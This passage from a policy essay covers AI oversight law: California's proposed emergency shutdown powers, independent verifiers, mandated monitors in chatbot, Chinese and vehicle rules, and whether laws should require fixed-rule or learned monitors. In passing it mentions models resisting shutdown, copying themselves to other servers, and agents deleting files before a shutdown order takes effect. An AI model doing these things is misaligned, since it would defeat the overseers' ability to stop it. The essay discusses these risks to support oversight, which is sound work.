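The proposal to assign verifiers addresses the conflict of interest in developers paying their own checkers. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The assigned verifiers would test and inspect models but would not intercept the models' actions.

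California would be able to order the shutdown of an AI model under a proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people could lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, even if the developer challenged it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger has passed.

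The report treats shutdown as a set of tested procedures, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Developers would arrange with cloud companies how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. The report also notes that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. The same obstacle prevents developers from adding monitors to models with published weights.

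These procedures would be valuable after a monitor fails, but they work much more slowly than a monitor. Even the report's proposed 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent catastrophic risks would give an agent time to send thousands of messages or delete every file it can reach. A shutdown order can stop an ongoing attack but can't undo any irreversible step already taken. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither California's plan nor similar proposals in Congress define the evidence needed to trigger such a shutdown. A monitor can't work until an engineer defines its trigger, but a legislature can grant the emergency power and leave officials to work out the trigger during the emergency.

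None of the report's proposals is law, and California cannot yet order a shutdown of this kind. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. In proposals of their own, Senator Josh Becker wants to regulate the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney wants safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned another order so that agencies could start preparing.

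The drafts could not yet be formal bills. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) explains that all unfinished bills lapsed on 30 November, and that the new legislature first meets on 7 December, then recesses until 4 January. The decision will therefore probably fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January and has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

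### Conditions on operating chatbots and cars

Some narrower laws already require a kind of monitoring as a condition of operation, just as airliners may not carry passengers without TCAS. Since November 2025, New York has barred companies from offering an AI companion, a chatbot designed for a lasting personal relationship, unless it has a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services. California introduced a similar condition in January 2026. Both laws apply to chatbots that were already in use, so companies without such a protocol had to add one. But the laws allow the detector to be part of the chatbot itself, so the detector may fail whenever the chatbot misunderstands the user.

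China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public to stop illegal output when they discover it and to correct the model. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to use keywords, classification models or other methods to check what users type, and to suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The listed methods thus include both fixed-rule and learned monitors. Much of what these monitors are meant to block is political speech, which shows that a duty to monitor can also serve censorship.

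UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to check itself for faults and to monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must make a controlled stop. Authorities apply these requirements when they approve a type of vehicle, so the regulation doesn't oblige owners to add anything to older cars.

In Britain, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for broader powers in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists a "power to stop", independent verification and enforceable containment among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

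### Whether a law should require a fixed-rule monitor

None of these laws requires a monitor to be non-learned. EASA's temporary limit on machine learning comes closest, but it is only guidance. The case for a non-learned monitor comes mostly from safety engineers such as Bloomfield and Rushby, who write about what a developer can justifiably claim rather than what a statute should require. Their reasons can still be adapted into an argument about law.

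A legal requirement for a fixed-rule monitor would be easy to check. An inspector could read the rule "no payment above $100", look at the gate that enforces it and try to make a larger payment. Checking a claim that a learned monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions would take hundreds of realistic test cases. A fixed-rule requirement would also leave companies less room to argue than vague wording does. A supplier can always claim that its system is "as resilient as possible", but it couldn't claim that a neural network meets a requirement for a written formula.

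However, a company could satisfy such a law with a useless monitor. A chatbot that refuses any message containing one of ten forbidden words has a fixed-rule monitor, even if that monitor misses nearly everything dangerous. The law would also have to specify what the monitor must catch, and someone would have to measure whether it does. This would make the requirement almost as hard to enforce as one that allowed learned monitors.

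The line between fixed and learned monitors is also less clear in law than in engineering. In the braking example, the deceleration of 6 m/s² would come from measurements on real cars, so a lawyer could describe the stopping-distance formula as fitted to data. AgentSpec's rules for household robots were readable, but a language model wrote them. One possible test comes from the AI Act's preamble, which excludes from the definition of AI any system based on rules defined only by people. This test would exclude the stopping-distance formula but might not exclude the household rules.

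This exclusion already gives suppliers a reason to prefer fixed rules. If the water company's monitor were a written formula, it would not be an AI system, and the high-risk duties would not apply. The supplier of a new neural-network monitor would need documentation, data checks and human oversight. The Act doesn't ban learned monitors, but it makes them more expensive, even where they would catch more bursts.

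The main objection to banning learned monitors is that it would leave some dangers without any monitor. Someone who writes "I won't be here tomorrow" may be going on holiday or considering suicide, and a list of words can't be used to distinguish the two. New York's duty to detect suicidal thoughts and the EU's ban on sexual images would be much harder to meet without trained models, as would a duty to block requests for help with chemical weapons.

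A second objection is that a statute would freeze the design. IEC 61508's advice against AI for fault correction, for instance, dates from 2010. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wants experts to write the standards because they can "nimbly adapt to evolving technology", and his bill would have the commission review them at least once a year. But making the standards easy to update also makes them easy to weaken, and under the July version of the bill, two of the commission's seven members would come from businesses that develop or use AI.

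Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours regulating results. The Assembly committee quotes his June 2026 essay, in which he compares advanced models to aircraft and argues that they should have to pass technical tests and audits before release. Developers could then use any monitor that works, including the learned ones his company builds. But tests alone can't show that the worst failures are rare enough, so aviation authorities also ask for evidence about design.

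Legislators could use both approaches, each for a different kind of danger. For actions that leave an exact record, such as payments, backup deletions or changes to access rights, a law could require a fixed rule that no learned component can overrule. For dangers that depend on meaning, it could require measured coverage and allow any kind of monitor. Regulators could list the recorded actions in a standard, which they could extend without a new statute.
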